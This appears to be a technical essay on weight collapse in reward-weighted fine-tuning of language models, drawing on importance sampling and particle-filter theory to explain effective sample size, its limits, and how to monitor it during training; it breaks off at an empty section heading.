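# Weight collapse in reward-weighted fine-tuning, and what particle filtering teaches about it

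## Reward-weighted fine-tuning and its likeness to a particle filter

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a language model on text it has produced. The model writes several answers (completions) to each question or instruction (prompt), and a second model, the reward model, gives each completion a score. The language model is then trained to raise the probability of these completions, as in ordinary supervised learning, except that each completion counts in proportion to its reward weight, exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is a number called the temperature. A lower temperature makes the weights more uneven.

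Because the weights are exponential in the score, a completion that scores 0.9 outweighs one that scores 0.4 by a factor of about 148 at a temperature of 0.1. If the scores spread widely enough relative to the temperature, one completion in a batch takes nearly all the weight, which is called weight collapse. If the reward model has overrated that completion, the language model learns the error. Statisticians encountered the same collapse decades ago in particle filters, algorithms that use a set of weighted guesses to track a changing quantity, such as the position of a ship on a noisy radar. They have developed ways to measure and reduce it. How much of this applies to language models depends on how similar the two procedures are, which depends on where the exponential comes from.

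### The tilted distribution

The exponential follows from an objective that is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives to completion x, and π(x) for the probability under the model to be found. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from π

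The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over samples from π, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far π has moved from π₀, and it is zero only when the two are identical. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start with the case where there is no KL penalty. The best model under the reward alone then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring completion, even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

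With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form. Both terms are averages over π, so they fit into one sum, and since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )

The quantity π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, which is also the average reward weight under the starting model, and define

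π⋆(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting π⋆ gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore the tilted distribution π⋆.

Suppose the starting model gives three completions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the tilted distribution is about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. At β = 0.5 it is about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. Halving the temperature turns a fairly even distribution into one that strongly favors the completion to which the starting model gave the lowest probability.

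Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) is a probability. Any reward with an upper bound can meet this assumption if a constant is subtracted from every reward. The subtraction doesn't change the posterior, because it scales exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

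It remains to get an actual network close to π⋆. One route is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters θ that give samples from π⋆ the highest average log-probability. Nobody can sample from π⋆ directly, but an average over π⋆ is a weighted average over π₀:

Σ π⋆(x) log πθ(x) = (1/Z) E[ exp(r(x)/β) log πθ(x) ], with x drawn from π₀

The right-hand side is supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own completions, with each completion weighted by exp(r/β). *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) derives it this way and proposes it as a way to align models without reinforcement learning.

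Maximising J minimises the reverse divergence, KL(πθ ‖ π⋆), while supervised training by weighted maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, KL(π⋆ ‖ πθ). Both have the same target, so a network able to represent π⋆ exactly would reach the same answer either way, but a real network may reach different answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) includes a proposition that the forward divergence strongly penalises a model for dropping a region of text that the training distribution covers. This is useful if the aim is to keep a model's variety. In practice, though, the training distribution is a finite set of weighted completions, so the penalty only helps preserve text that carries weight in that set.

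### From robot arms to language models

Learning by imitating one's own better attempts is older than the language models that now use it. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had proposed in 1989. The procedure can change the parameters a great deal at once, rather than climbing a gradient in small steps, and they gave conditions under which the average return still rises. They proved this by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical algorithm that alternates between computing weights for the data and refitting a model to the weighted data.

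Exponential weighting came in through robotics, when Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted simulated robot arms to learn motor commands without dangerous jumps in behaviour. The expectation-maximisation argument requires positive weights, but their rewards were negative costs with no lower limit. They therefore weighted each attempt by exp(−τc), where c is its cost and τ corresponds to 1/β, and divided the weights by their sum. The update is then a weighted least-squares regression of commands on states. The algorithm also resets τ at each step to the reciprocal of the weighted average cost, so the temperature, 1/τ, falls as the arm improves. In a one-dimensional test problem, this adaptation made learning four times as fast.

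*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) showed that a transformation of this type can change which policy is best, contrary to what Peters and Schaal believed (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions). For example, suppose one action always returns 1 and another returns 0 or 1.9 with equal probability. The second has the lower average return, 0.95, but at β = 1 its average weight is about 3.8, against 2.7 for the first, because exponential weights favour variable returns. This problem doesn't arise when each completion has a fixed score, since the exponential keeps scores in order, but it does when scores are noisy. The paper's convergence proof therefore uses positive returns directly as weights, without an exponential. It also assumes that the policy can take any form.

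In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced the return with the advantage, which is the return minus a learned estimate of what the policy usually earns in that state. Their derivation maximises the expected improvement over the policy that collected the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from it, and β is the multiplier on that limit. They report that the baseline made a large difference in practice. For a language model, the baseline has no effect if the weights are normalised within each prompt, because it multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same factor. Otherwise, it keeps an easy prompt, on which every completion scores well, from outweighing a hard one. Peng and colleagues also capped the weights, because occasional very large weights made the gradients explode.

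Several papers apply the method to language models. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, recast learning from stored conversations as reward-weighted fine-tuning. They trained models to reason about an answer or ask a clarifying question within a fixed number of turns, and found higher rewards and better language than with unweighted supervised training or with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the common practice of filtering data and training on what passes is the same method with weights of 0 and 1. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, applied exponential weights to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words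 in any order instead of writing from left to right. Weighted supervised training does not need the probability of a whole completion, which would take too much computation for such models. Chen and colleagues warn that reweighting samples to the full tilt in one step is "usually an untenable strategy" because the weights vary too much, so they approach the target in small increments.

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares exponential weights with GRPO, a widely used method that subtracts the average reward of a prompt's group of completions, so that below-average completions receive negative weights and training pushes their probability down. Exponential weights are always positive, so training imitates every completion in the batch to some degree, though it imitates the bad ones less. *BRAT* makes this precise by splitting the loss against the tilted distribution into two parts.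 The first part imitates the starting model. The second weights each completion by exp(r/β)/Z − 1, which averages to zero and contains all the information about reward. At the start of training, the imitation part has no gradient on average because the model still matches the starting model, but on a finite batch its gradient does not cancel exactly and adds noise.

A measurement in the same paper shows that small groups overfit even when their weights are nearly even, so weight collapse can't explain all overfitting. Using 128 mathematics prompts and three base models, Zhou and colleagues computed an update from 16 completions per prompt and measured how well the resulting change in log-probabilities aligned with the reward part of the loss. On 48 other completions to the same prompts, the alignment was about a ninth as strong as on the original 16, though still clearly above chance. Rewards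 lay between 0 and 1 and β was 1, so no completion could weigh more than 2.72 times as much as another.

### Importance sampling and the particle filter

Replacing the average over π⋆ with a weighted average over π₀ is an example of importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution (the target) using samples from another (the proposal). Each sample gets the weight w = target probability / proposal probability, which corrects for the proposal drawing it more or less often than the target would. For this to work, the proposal must be able to produce everything the target can.

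Often the target is known only up to a constant, as π⋆ is when nobody has computed Z. The remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights:

estimate of the average of f = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Each wᵢ / Σ wᵢ is a normalised weight, and any constant factor in the weights cancels. For the tilted distribution, the ratio π⋆/π₀ is exp(r/β)/Z, so Z cancels and the normalised importance weights equal the normalised reward weights. In fine-tuning, the function f is the gradient of a completion's log-probability. Self-normalised estimates are biased towards the starting model, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. In the extreme case of one completion per prompt, with normalisation within the prompt, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the reward, and training only imitates the starting model.

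A particle filter repeats importance sampling over time to infer a changing hidden state from a noisy observation at each step. *Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lindsten, 2025) describes the simplest version, the bootstrap particle filter. It starts with N particles, each a guess at the state, all with weight 1/N. At every step it moves each particle by sampling from the proposal, which here is a model of how the state changes. It then weights each particle by the likelihood, the probability of the new observation if that particle were the true state, and normalises the weights. Before the next move it resamples, drawing N particles with probabilities given by the weights, so that good guesses multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.

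The correspondence with fine-tuning runs as follows.

| Particle filter | Reward-weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Particle: one guess at the hidden state | One completion |
| Proposal: the model that moves particles forward | The starting model that generates completions |
| Likelihood of the observation given the particle | Exponentiated reward, exp(r/β) |
| Normalised weight | The completion's share of the training loss |
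| Posterior distribution of the state | Tilted distribution |
| Resampling in proportion to weight | Drawing a training set in proportion to reward weight |
| Next time step | Next round of generating and scoring |

One round of reward-weighted fine-tuning exactly matches one weighting step in a particle filter. Jiao and colleagues analyse "soft" best-of-N, which draws N completions from the starting model and keeps one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is a resampling step that keeps only one particle. If rewards are bounded, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. As β goes to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N, which always keeps the highest-scoring completion.

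The likeness weakens over several rounds. A particle filter receives a new observation at each step, so every weighting adds information, whereas a fine-tuning loop usually reuses the same reward model. If each round fitted its target perfectly, k rounds at temperature β would produce the starting model tilted by exp(kr/β), the same as one round at temperature β/k. Repeated rounds therefore count the same evidence k times, including any errors in it.

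The likelihood in a filter describes a sensor, so an engineer can check its width against the sensor's actual noise. There is no comparable check for choosing β in the exponentiated reward, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings. The two methods also use their weighted samples differently. A filter's weighted particles are its estimate, whereas the weighted samples in fine-tuning are training data for a network, which will generalise from them to prompts and completions outside the batch.

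### Reward weights and policy-ratio weights

Much of the recent literature on uneven weights in language-model training concerns a different quantity, the policy-ratio weight. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates on the same batch, and after the first update the model differs from the one that generated the batch. The standard correction weights each sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This weight corrects for stale data and does not include the reward.

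Qin and Springenberg's derivation uses both the policy ratio and the reward as weights. The expected reward of the current model, estimated from another model's samples, is the average of the policy ratio times the reward. Since any positive number is at least one plus its logarithm, replacing the ratio with one plus its logarithm gives a lower bound when rewards are positive. Up to a constant, this bound is the reward-weighted log-likelihood. Reward-weighted training can therefore omit the ratio, but the bound it optimises loosens as the model moves away from the one that produced the data. Zhou and colleagues also treat the two weights as separate factors. In their comparison, reward-weighted regression has an exponential reward factor and a ratio factor fixed at 1, whereas GRPO has a centred reward and a ratio that it cuts off beyond a threshold.

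The policy-ratio weight and the reward weight spread for different reasons. A completion's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments), so the logarithm of the policy-ratio weight is a sum over tokens. If each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum would have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a completion of 100 tokens and 5 for one of 10,000. A 10,000-token completion whose log-weight was one standard deviation above the mean would have about 148 times the weight of one at the mean. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) attributes the dominance of a few samples in each update to this product structure. The logarithm of the reward weight is r/β, which does not depend on length unless the reward is itself a sum over tokens.

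Weights can quickly become uneven even when they apply to single tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the effective sample size of such weights, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted batch is worth. It fell below half the batch when the current model's log-probabilities were on average only 0.15 nats per token lower than the generating model's. If the differences had followed a Gaussian distribution with the same average, it would have been about 74 per cent of the batch. It was probably lower because the log-probabilities of most tokens had hardly changed while those of a few had changed a lot.

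The ratio of two samples' normalised weights is the exponential of the difference between their log-weights, so a gap of 2.3 makes one weight about ten times the other, whether the gap comes from rewards or from drifting probabilities. When completions from an earlier model are used to tilt the current one, each completion's reward weight is multiplied by the weight that corrects for the change in model, so their logarithms add. Peng and colleagues note that such corrections increase variance when reward-weighted regression reuses old data, and they avoid the increase by treating the stored data as the output of a mixture of past policies.

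Formulas for how concentration depends on the spread of log-weights therefore hold for both policy-ratio weights and reward weights. Findings about when concentration begins and how to respond are harder to transfer from one kind to the other. Policy-ratio weights all equal 1 when the current model generated the batch. They become uneven only as training changes the model, and drawing new samples from the updated model resets them to 1. Reward weights are uneven from the first update, to a degree that depends on β, and new samples from the same model at the same temperature will be just as uneven. The trainer can also compute a policy ratio from two known models, so a large ratio reflects a real difference between them. A large reward weight may reflect either a good completion or a reward model error, and the trainer can't tell which from the weight alone.

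## Effective sample size: what it measures and what it misses

The weights do show, however, how far a few completions dominate a batch. The usual measure is the effective sample size (ESS). For N samples with weights w₁ to w_N, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It is N when all weights are equal and 1 when one sample holds everything. If k samples share the weight equally and the rest have none, it is k. Z cancels, as it does in the normalised weights. The formula bears the name of Leslie Kish, a survey statistician. Users of particle filters took it from a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong.

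Suppose a model writes eight completions to one prompt, and their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 3.0. At β = 1, the reward weights range from 1 to 20.1. They add up to 33.24 and their squares add up to 432.0, so the ESS is 33.24² / 432.0 = 2.56. The top completion has 60 per cent of the weight. The other seven alone have an ESS of 6.06, so most of the unevenness comes from a single score. At β = 0.5, the ESS of all eight falls to 1.15 and the top completion has 93 per cent of the weight.

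In *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, Martino and Elvira (2026) interpret the ESS in terms of drawing samples in pairs, with replacement and with probabilities equal to the normalised weights. The ESS is the average number of pairs needed to get one that contains the same sample twice.

### The variance argument

The simplest justification for ESS is that it measures how noisy a weighted average is. If we average independent numbers, each with variance s², using fixed normalised weights, the result has variance s² times the sum of the squared weights, or s²/ESS. A plain average of n such numbers has variance s²/n, so the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of ESS numbers. In fine-tuning, the numbers are the gradients of the completions' log-probabilities. *Stable Asynchrony* applies this argument to policy-ratio weights, assuming that the weights and gradients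 are only weakly correlated.

The condition is needed because importance weights aren't fixed in advance: the same completion determines both its weight and its gradient. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed the full derivation, part of which they could not find in any published article. Kong defined the true ESS as N times a ratio of two variances: that of a plain average over N samples from the target, and that of the weighted average over N samples from the proposal. Let W be the weight scaled to average 1 under the starting model, f the quantity to be averaged, and f̄ its mean under the tilted distribution. For large N,

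N × variance of the weighted average ≈ E⋆[W (f − f̄)²] = E⋆[W] Var⋆(f) + Cov⋆(W, (f − f̄)²)

where the stars mark averages over the tilted distribution. Direct sampling from the target would give Var⋆(f) alone. If the covariance is negligible, the ratio of the two is E⋆[W], which equals 1 + Var(W) under the starting model. The ESS is then N / (1 + Var(W)), and estimating that variance from the batch gives the usual formula.

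The covariance is positive when heavily weighted completions have gradients far from the average, and the update is then noisier than the ESS suggests. This may well be common, since a completion to which the model gives low probability tends to have a large gradient. Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the size of f before applying the formula. If the top completion in the batch of eight had a gradient twice as long as the others, the ESS at β = 1 would fall from 2.56 to 1.73. *Stable Asynchrony* already computes a gradient norm for every completion, for a different purpose, with little extra computation. But a norm doesn't capture direction. In *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021) consider it a crucial shortcoming that existing ESS measures don't account for estimates with many components, and a gradient has one component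 for each parameter.

### From the spread of rewards to the effective sample size

The variance of W is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted distribution from the starting model, Σ (π⋆ − π₀)² / π₀, so N/ESS approaches 1 + χ² as the batch grows. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound on the error of self-normalised averages. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the bias and the mean squared error are each at most 4(1 + χ²)/N, or roughly 4/ESS. In the earlier model, whose three possible completions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the ESS of a large batch is 51 per cent of N at β = 1 and 19 per cent at β = 0.5.

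If rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the fraction has a simple form. The average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the average of its square is exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

ESS/N = exp(−σ²/β²)

The mean reward cancels, and the effective sample size fraction depends only on σ/β. The fraction is 78 per cent when σ/β is 0.5, 50 per cent at 0.83, 37 per cent at 1 and 2 per cent at 2. Halving the temperature β raises the fraction to the fourth power.

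For the seven lower completions in the batch, σ is 0.38 and the formula gives 6.05 at β = 1, close to the measured 6.06. With the outlier included, σ is 0.88 and the formula gives 3.67, well above the measured 2.56, because one score so far from the rest doesn't fit a Gaussian. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the formula's result to 0.35, which is impossible for a real batch because measured ESS is always at least 1. The formula describes the limit of many samples, and the number needed to approach that limit depends on the strength of the tilt.

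Gaussian rewards also show how much the neglected covariance can matter. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean by σ/β standard deviations and doesn't change its width. When estimating the average reward under the tilt, including the covariance gives a true ESS fraction of exp(−σ²/β²) / (1 + σ²/β²). At σ = β, the usual formula gives 37 per cent, but the true figure is 18 per cent. Elvira and colleagues simulated the same situation, with a target and a proposal of equal width and means up to three standard deviations apart. With 4, 16 and 256 samples, the formula overestimated the true ESS every time, and by more as the means moved apart.

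The formula can also underestimate the true ESS, and it often did when the proposal had the same mean as the target but a larger width. With 16 or 256 samples, the true ESS exceeded N over part of the range, because a wide proposal draws more of the extreme values that contribute most to the variance of a mean. A low ESS from the formula therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is bad.

### Entropy and the largest weight

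The weights can also be summarised by the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ), where w̄ᵢ is a normalised weight, or by one divided by the largest w̄ᵢ. Both measures range from 1 to N and equal k when k samples share all the weight equally. For the batch of eight, they compare with the ESS as follows.

| Batch | Entropy version | ESS | 1 / largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions, β = 1 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
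| Eight completions, β = 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Seven completions (no outlier), β = 1 | 6.50 | 6.06 | 3.96 |

Martino and Elvira place all three in one family, (Σ w̄ᵢᵅ)^(1/(1−α)). The order α is 2 for the ESS, tends to 1 for the entropy version and goes to infinity for the version based on the largest weight. A higher order gives the heavy samples more influence and never gives a larger value, so the values in each row of the table fall from left to right. In simulations of two scenarios, orders above 2 came closest to Kong's variance ratio, which suggests that the usual formula's values were too high there.

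The ESS also bounds the largest weight between 1/ESS and 1/√ESS. An ESS of 4 can mean four completions with 25 per cent of the weight each, or one with nearly 50 per cent and a long tail of small ones. Even with an ESS of 100, one completion can hold almost a tenth of the total weight. A trainer worried about learning from a single overrated completion should therefore log the largest weight as well.

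The entropy version is useful when rewards have a heavy upper tail. It estimates N exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the tilted distribution from the starting model. For Gaussian rewards this KL is σ²/2β², so the entropy fraction is the square root of the ESS fraction. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) recommends the entropy version when the weights have infinite variance but the KL is finite, which can happen with reward weights. If high rewards become rarer like exp(−r/s), for some constant s, the tilted distribution exists for any β above s, but the variance of the weights is finite only for β above 2s. For β between s and 2s, the true ESS fraction is zero. This isn't directly visible in a batch, because the weights in any finite sample have a finite variance. As *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) illustrates, that sample variance keeps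 growing as more draws come in.

### When the best answer is missing from the batch

Suppose the starting model finds an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts. The reward model scores this answer 10 and everything else 0, and β is 1. The tilted distribution puts 96 per cent of its probability on the excellent answer. A batch of 64 completions will miss it 94 per cent of the time, in which case all the weights are equal and the ESS is 64, its maximum. If the answer appears once, the ESS drops to 1.01. As the number of samples grows, the ESS divided by the number of samples approaches about 0.1 per cent.

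If the reward is accurate, the batch with the lowest possible effective sample size is the only one that contains what the model should learn. Deleting the top completion from the batch of eight raises the effective sample size, whether that completion was an excellent answer or a reward-model error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that a variance computed from the sample is inherently unreliable for judging whether an estimate has converged. They also prove that with far too few samples for the distance between proposal and target, a self-normalised estimate will very probably assign zero probability to the region where the weights are high, which in many large problems holds most of the target. The ESS of such a sample measures only how even the weights are over the part of the target that the proposal happened to reach. A high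 ESS therefore gives little reassurance unless the trainer has other evidence that the starting model can produce the best answers, though a low ESS is still a reason to look closer. One easy check is to enlarge the batch. If the ESS fraction keeps falling, the larger batches are still turning up rarer completions with higher weights.

Even a correct ESS only compares weighted samples with the same number of samples drawn directly from the target. Elvira and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event when the target and proposal are identical, so the true ESS and the formula both equal N. The relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A batch equivalent to 64 draws from the tilted distribution can still be too small for a behaviour that appears in one draw in a thousand.

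### Near-duplicates

The formula uses only the weights, so it counts two nearly identical completions as two samples. Suppose four of eight completions are the same solution in slightly different words, each with a reward of 3, and the other four are unrelated attempts with a reward of 0. At β = 1 the ESS is 4.4, although one solution holds 95 per cent of the weight. Counting its four versions as one sample with their combined weight gives an ESS of 1.1.

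If the model drew its completions independently, the repeats show that it often writes this solution, and four draws are better evidence of that than one. So 4.4 is a reasonable measure of sampling noise. But 1.1 is much closer to the number of different solutions that training will reinforce, and a reward model that overrates one version will probably overrate all four.

Ecologists use the same formula to measure diversity, as Martino and Elvira point out, but they apply it to the shares of species, not of individual animals. A trainer could do the same for mathematics problems by grouping completions by final answer. Open-ended writing requires a measure of similarity to decide which completions count as the same answer, and the result will depend on the measure chosen.

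A more serious problem is that the variance argument fails when completions aren't independent, as when they are copies made by resampling or continuations of a shared opening. If every pair of gradients has correlation c, the variance of the weighted average is s² (c + (1 − c)/ESS). With c = 0.2, the seven completions with an ESS of 6.06 give the same variance as about 3 independent, equally weighted ones, and no batch can be equivalent to more than 5. Elvira and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all weights are equal straight after resampling, so the ESS equals N even if every particle is a copy of the same one.

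### Weights within and across prompts

A training batch usually contains many prompts, so the trainer has to choose whether to normalise the weights within each prompt or over the whole batch. This choice affects both the training and the measured effective sample size.

Suppose a batch has two prompts with four completions each. Every completion to the easy prompt scores 5 and every completion to the hard one scores 0. At β = 1, pooling the weights gives an ESS of 4.05 out of 8, and the hard prompt gets less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Within each prompt, the weights are equal and the ESS is 4 out of 4, so the low pooled figure reflects the difference in difficulty between the prompts.

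Each prompt has its own tilted distribution and its own normalising constant Z, which stays in the weights if they are pooled across prompts instead of normalised within each one. Kong's derivation also assumes that all samples come from one proposal, which is not true of a batch with several prompts. Policy-ratio weights are easier to pool than reward weights, which have no common average across prompts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for single tokens, the policy ratio averages exactly 1 at every point in a text if the two models differ only in their parameters.

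Normalising within prompts solves the training problem, but a single ESS for the whole batch can still mislead. If P prompts count equally, the batch ESS is P times the harmonic mean of their separate values. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with eight completions each. If 63 prompts have equal weights and the last has collapsed onto one completion, the batch ESS is 462 out of 512, or 90 per cent, which gives no sign of the collapse. If instead every prompt looks like the batch of eight at β = 0.5, the ESS is 73, which may seem adequate but is only 14 per cent of 512. The distribution of ESS over prompts, or at least its lowest values, reveals both problems.

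The ESS can be misleading for small groups of completions because it doesn't measure the bias towards the starting model. A prompt with a single completion always has the maximum ESS, 1 out of 1, even though its reward has no influence on training. Elvira and colleagues note that Kong's ratio compares only variances, so it overstates the quality of the estimate for small samples.

### Watching the effective sample size during training

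The best evidence on ESS as a warning sign comes from policy-ratio weights. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) monitored ESS while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems. Their system updates the generating model's parameters in the middle of a completion, so one completion can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The oldest tokens it trained on were further out of date than those in any conventional setup they compared. ESS was still similar to that of conventional training with eight updates per batch, which indicates that the data matched the current model better than the age of those tokens suggested.

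*Stable Asynchrony* trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, using completions from a model ten updates behind, and the run failed. The ESS of whole-completion weights fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generating and the current model rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy dropped. Part of the paper's remedy is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the ESS fraction to its value on fresh data, so that noisier batches cause smaller updates.

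The 2026 study of training-inference mismatch gives the most exact timing. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each step used 64 prompts with eight completions each. The generating model kept its initial parameters throughout, so the data became staler at every step, and a policy-ratio weight on each token, cut off at 2, corrected for this. To measure the damage, the study divided the trained model's KL divergence from a model trained on fresh data by the divergence between two independent runs on fresh data. A value of 1 means the divergence is no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

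On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ESS fell below half the batch at step 11, three steps earlier than a Gaussian calculation predicted. The deviation also left the range of ordinary variation at step 11. It rose from 1.4 at step 10 to 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. By step 40 the model solved 0.5 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 33 per cent before training and 58 per cent after training on fresh data. The smaller model drifted more slowly, reaching a deviation of 4.5 at step 40.

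In this run the ESS fell below one half as the deviation began, which was too late to predict it but well before the worst damage. Copying the current parameters to the generating model whenever the ESS fell below one half, with the same token weights, cut the deviation at step 40 from 115 to 2.6 and raised average accuracy from 0.5 to 37 per cent, although one of the three runs still collapsed. In single runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, the same rule made almost no difference (51.0 per cent accuracy without it and 50.4 with it). The evidence for one half as a threshold therefore comes mainly from one model and one task.

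Another comparison in the study favours the ESS over the more common KL divergence. The study tested its own method, which adds further corrections to the token weights, with and without refreshing the generating model. Without refreshes, two of three runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended below the accuracy of the untrained model. The KL divergence did not reveal this, because it was measured on text from the outdated generating model, and the damage was in text that this model almost never writes. In the three runs with refreshes, the ESS fell below one half once each, at steps 20, 35 and 36, and the refreshes that followed kept all three from collapsing.

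The threshold doesn't carry over to reward weights. With Gaussian rewards, their ESS is below one half from the first step whenever σ exceeds 0.83β, because the trainer chose a strong tilt. Changes at a fixed temperature are more informative. If the ESS within prompts falls, the scores have spread out or an outlier has appeared, and the obvious next step is to read the completions with the largest weights. If it rises, the scores within each prompt have become more alike, possibly because the weaker completions have improved or because the model now writes the same answer every time. The ESS is the same in both cases, so the trainer also has to count the distinct answers.

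## When one sample takes nearly all the weight

In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) studied weight collapse in the particle filters that weather forecasters had hoped to use. They defined collapse as the largest normalised weight tending to 1 as the problem grows. This is a limit, so a finite batch has no exact point at which it collapses. In the earlier batch of eight completions, the largest weight rises steadily as β falls and reaches 99.9 per cent at β = 0.25.

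Weight collapse is different from a loss of variety in what the model writes, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model always gives the same answer, every sample gets the same reward and therefore the same weight. The weights can collapse even when a batch contains eight completely different completions, if one of them scores far higher than the rest. Training on collapsed weights may reduce the model's variety later, but the weights describe only one batch.

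In *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) call a particle that is copied during resampling an ancestor, and its copies offspring. Weight collapse leaves almost all the new particles with the same ancestor, but ancestors also disappear when the weights are even. If we resample N equally weighted particles by drawing N times independently with replacement, each particle has a probability of (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37 per cent for large N, of leaving no offspring. After enough rounds, all the particles descend from one ancestor, even if the weights never collapsed.

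### Why the largest weight takes over

If the observation in a particle filter has d independent components, the logarithm of each particle's weight is a sum of d terms. For large d, the log-weights are roughly Gaussian across particles, with a standard deviation s that grows like √d. Each log-weight is then a constant plus sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw, and the constant cancels when the weights are normalised.

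Number the draws from the largest, Z₁, to the smallest, Z_N. Dividing every weight by the largest one gives

largest normalised weight = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−s(Z₁ − Zᵢ))), summing over the other N − 1 samples

The weight collapses if this sum goes to zero, which depends on how far the top draw is from the others. The chance that a Gaussian draw exceeds a height a falls roughly like exp(−a²/2), so the largest of N draws lies near √(2 log N). The chance of exceeding that height by a further x falls like exp(−x√(2 log N)), so the typical gap between the two largest draws is about 1/√(2 log N). This gap is about 0.3 for a thousand draws and 0.2 for a million.

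The largest weight is therefore typically about exp(s/√(2 log N)) times the second largest. For s = 10, this factor is about 15 with a thousand particles and 7 with a million. Adding particles brings the top two weights closer together, but very slowly.

Bengtsson and colleagues calculate that when s is large compared with √(2 log N), all the other particles together weigh on average about √(2 log N)/s times as much as the top particle. This ratio goes to zero whenever s² grows faster than log N. To avoid collapse, log N has to grow at least as fast as s², so N has to grow exponentially with the variance of the log-weights.

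Their simulations used d = 10, 50 and 100 dimensions with d^2.5 particles, which is 316 particles at the smallest setting and 100,000 at the largest. Over 400 runs of each setting, the largest weight still moved towards 1. They also tried observation noise with much heavier tails, which other researchers had used to try to prevent collapse. The weights still collapsed, but more slowly, so the simulations went up to 400 dimensions and 3.2 million particles to show the collapse.

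The simulations suggest that collapse occurs more widely than the general proof establishes. The proof requires log N to grow more slowly than the cube root of d, because a Gaussian approximation to a sum is least reliable in the tail, where the largest draws are. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) closes most of this gap for Gaussian systems by proving collapse whenever log N times log d grows more slowly than d.

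### Dimension, variance and the length of a completion

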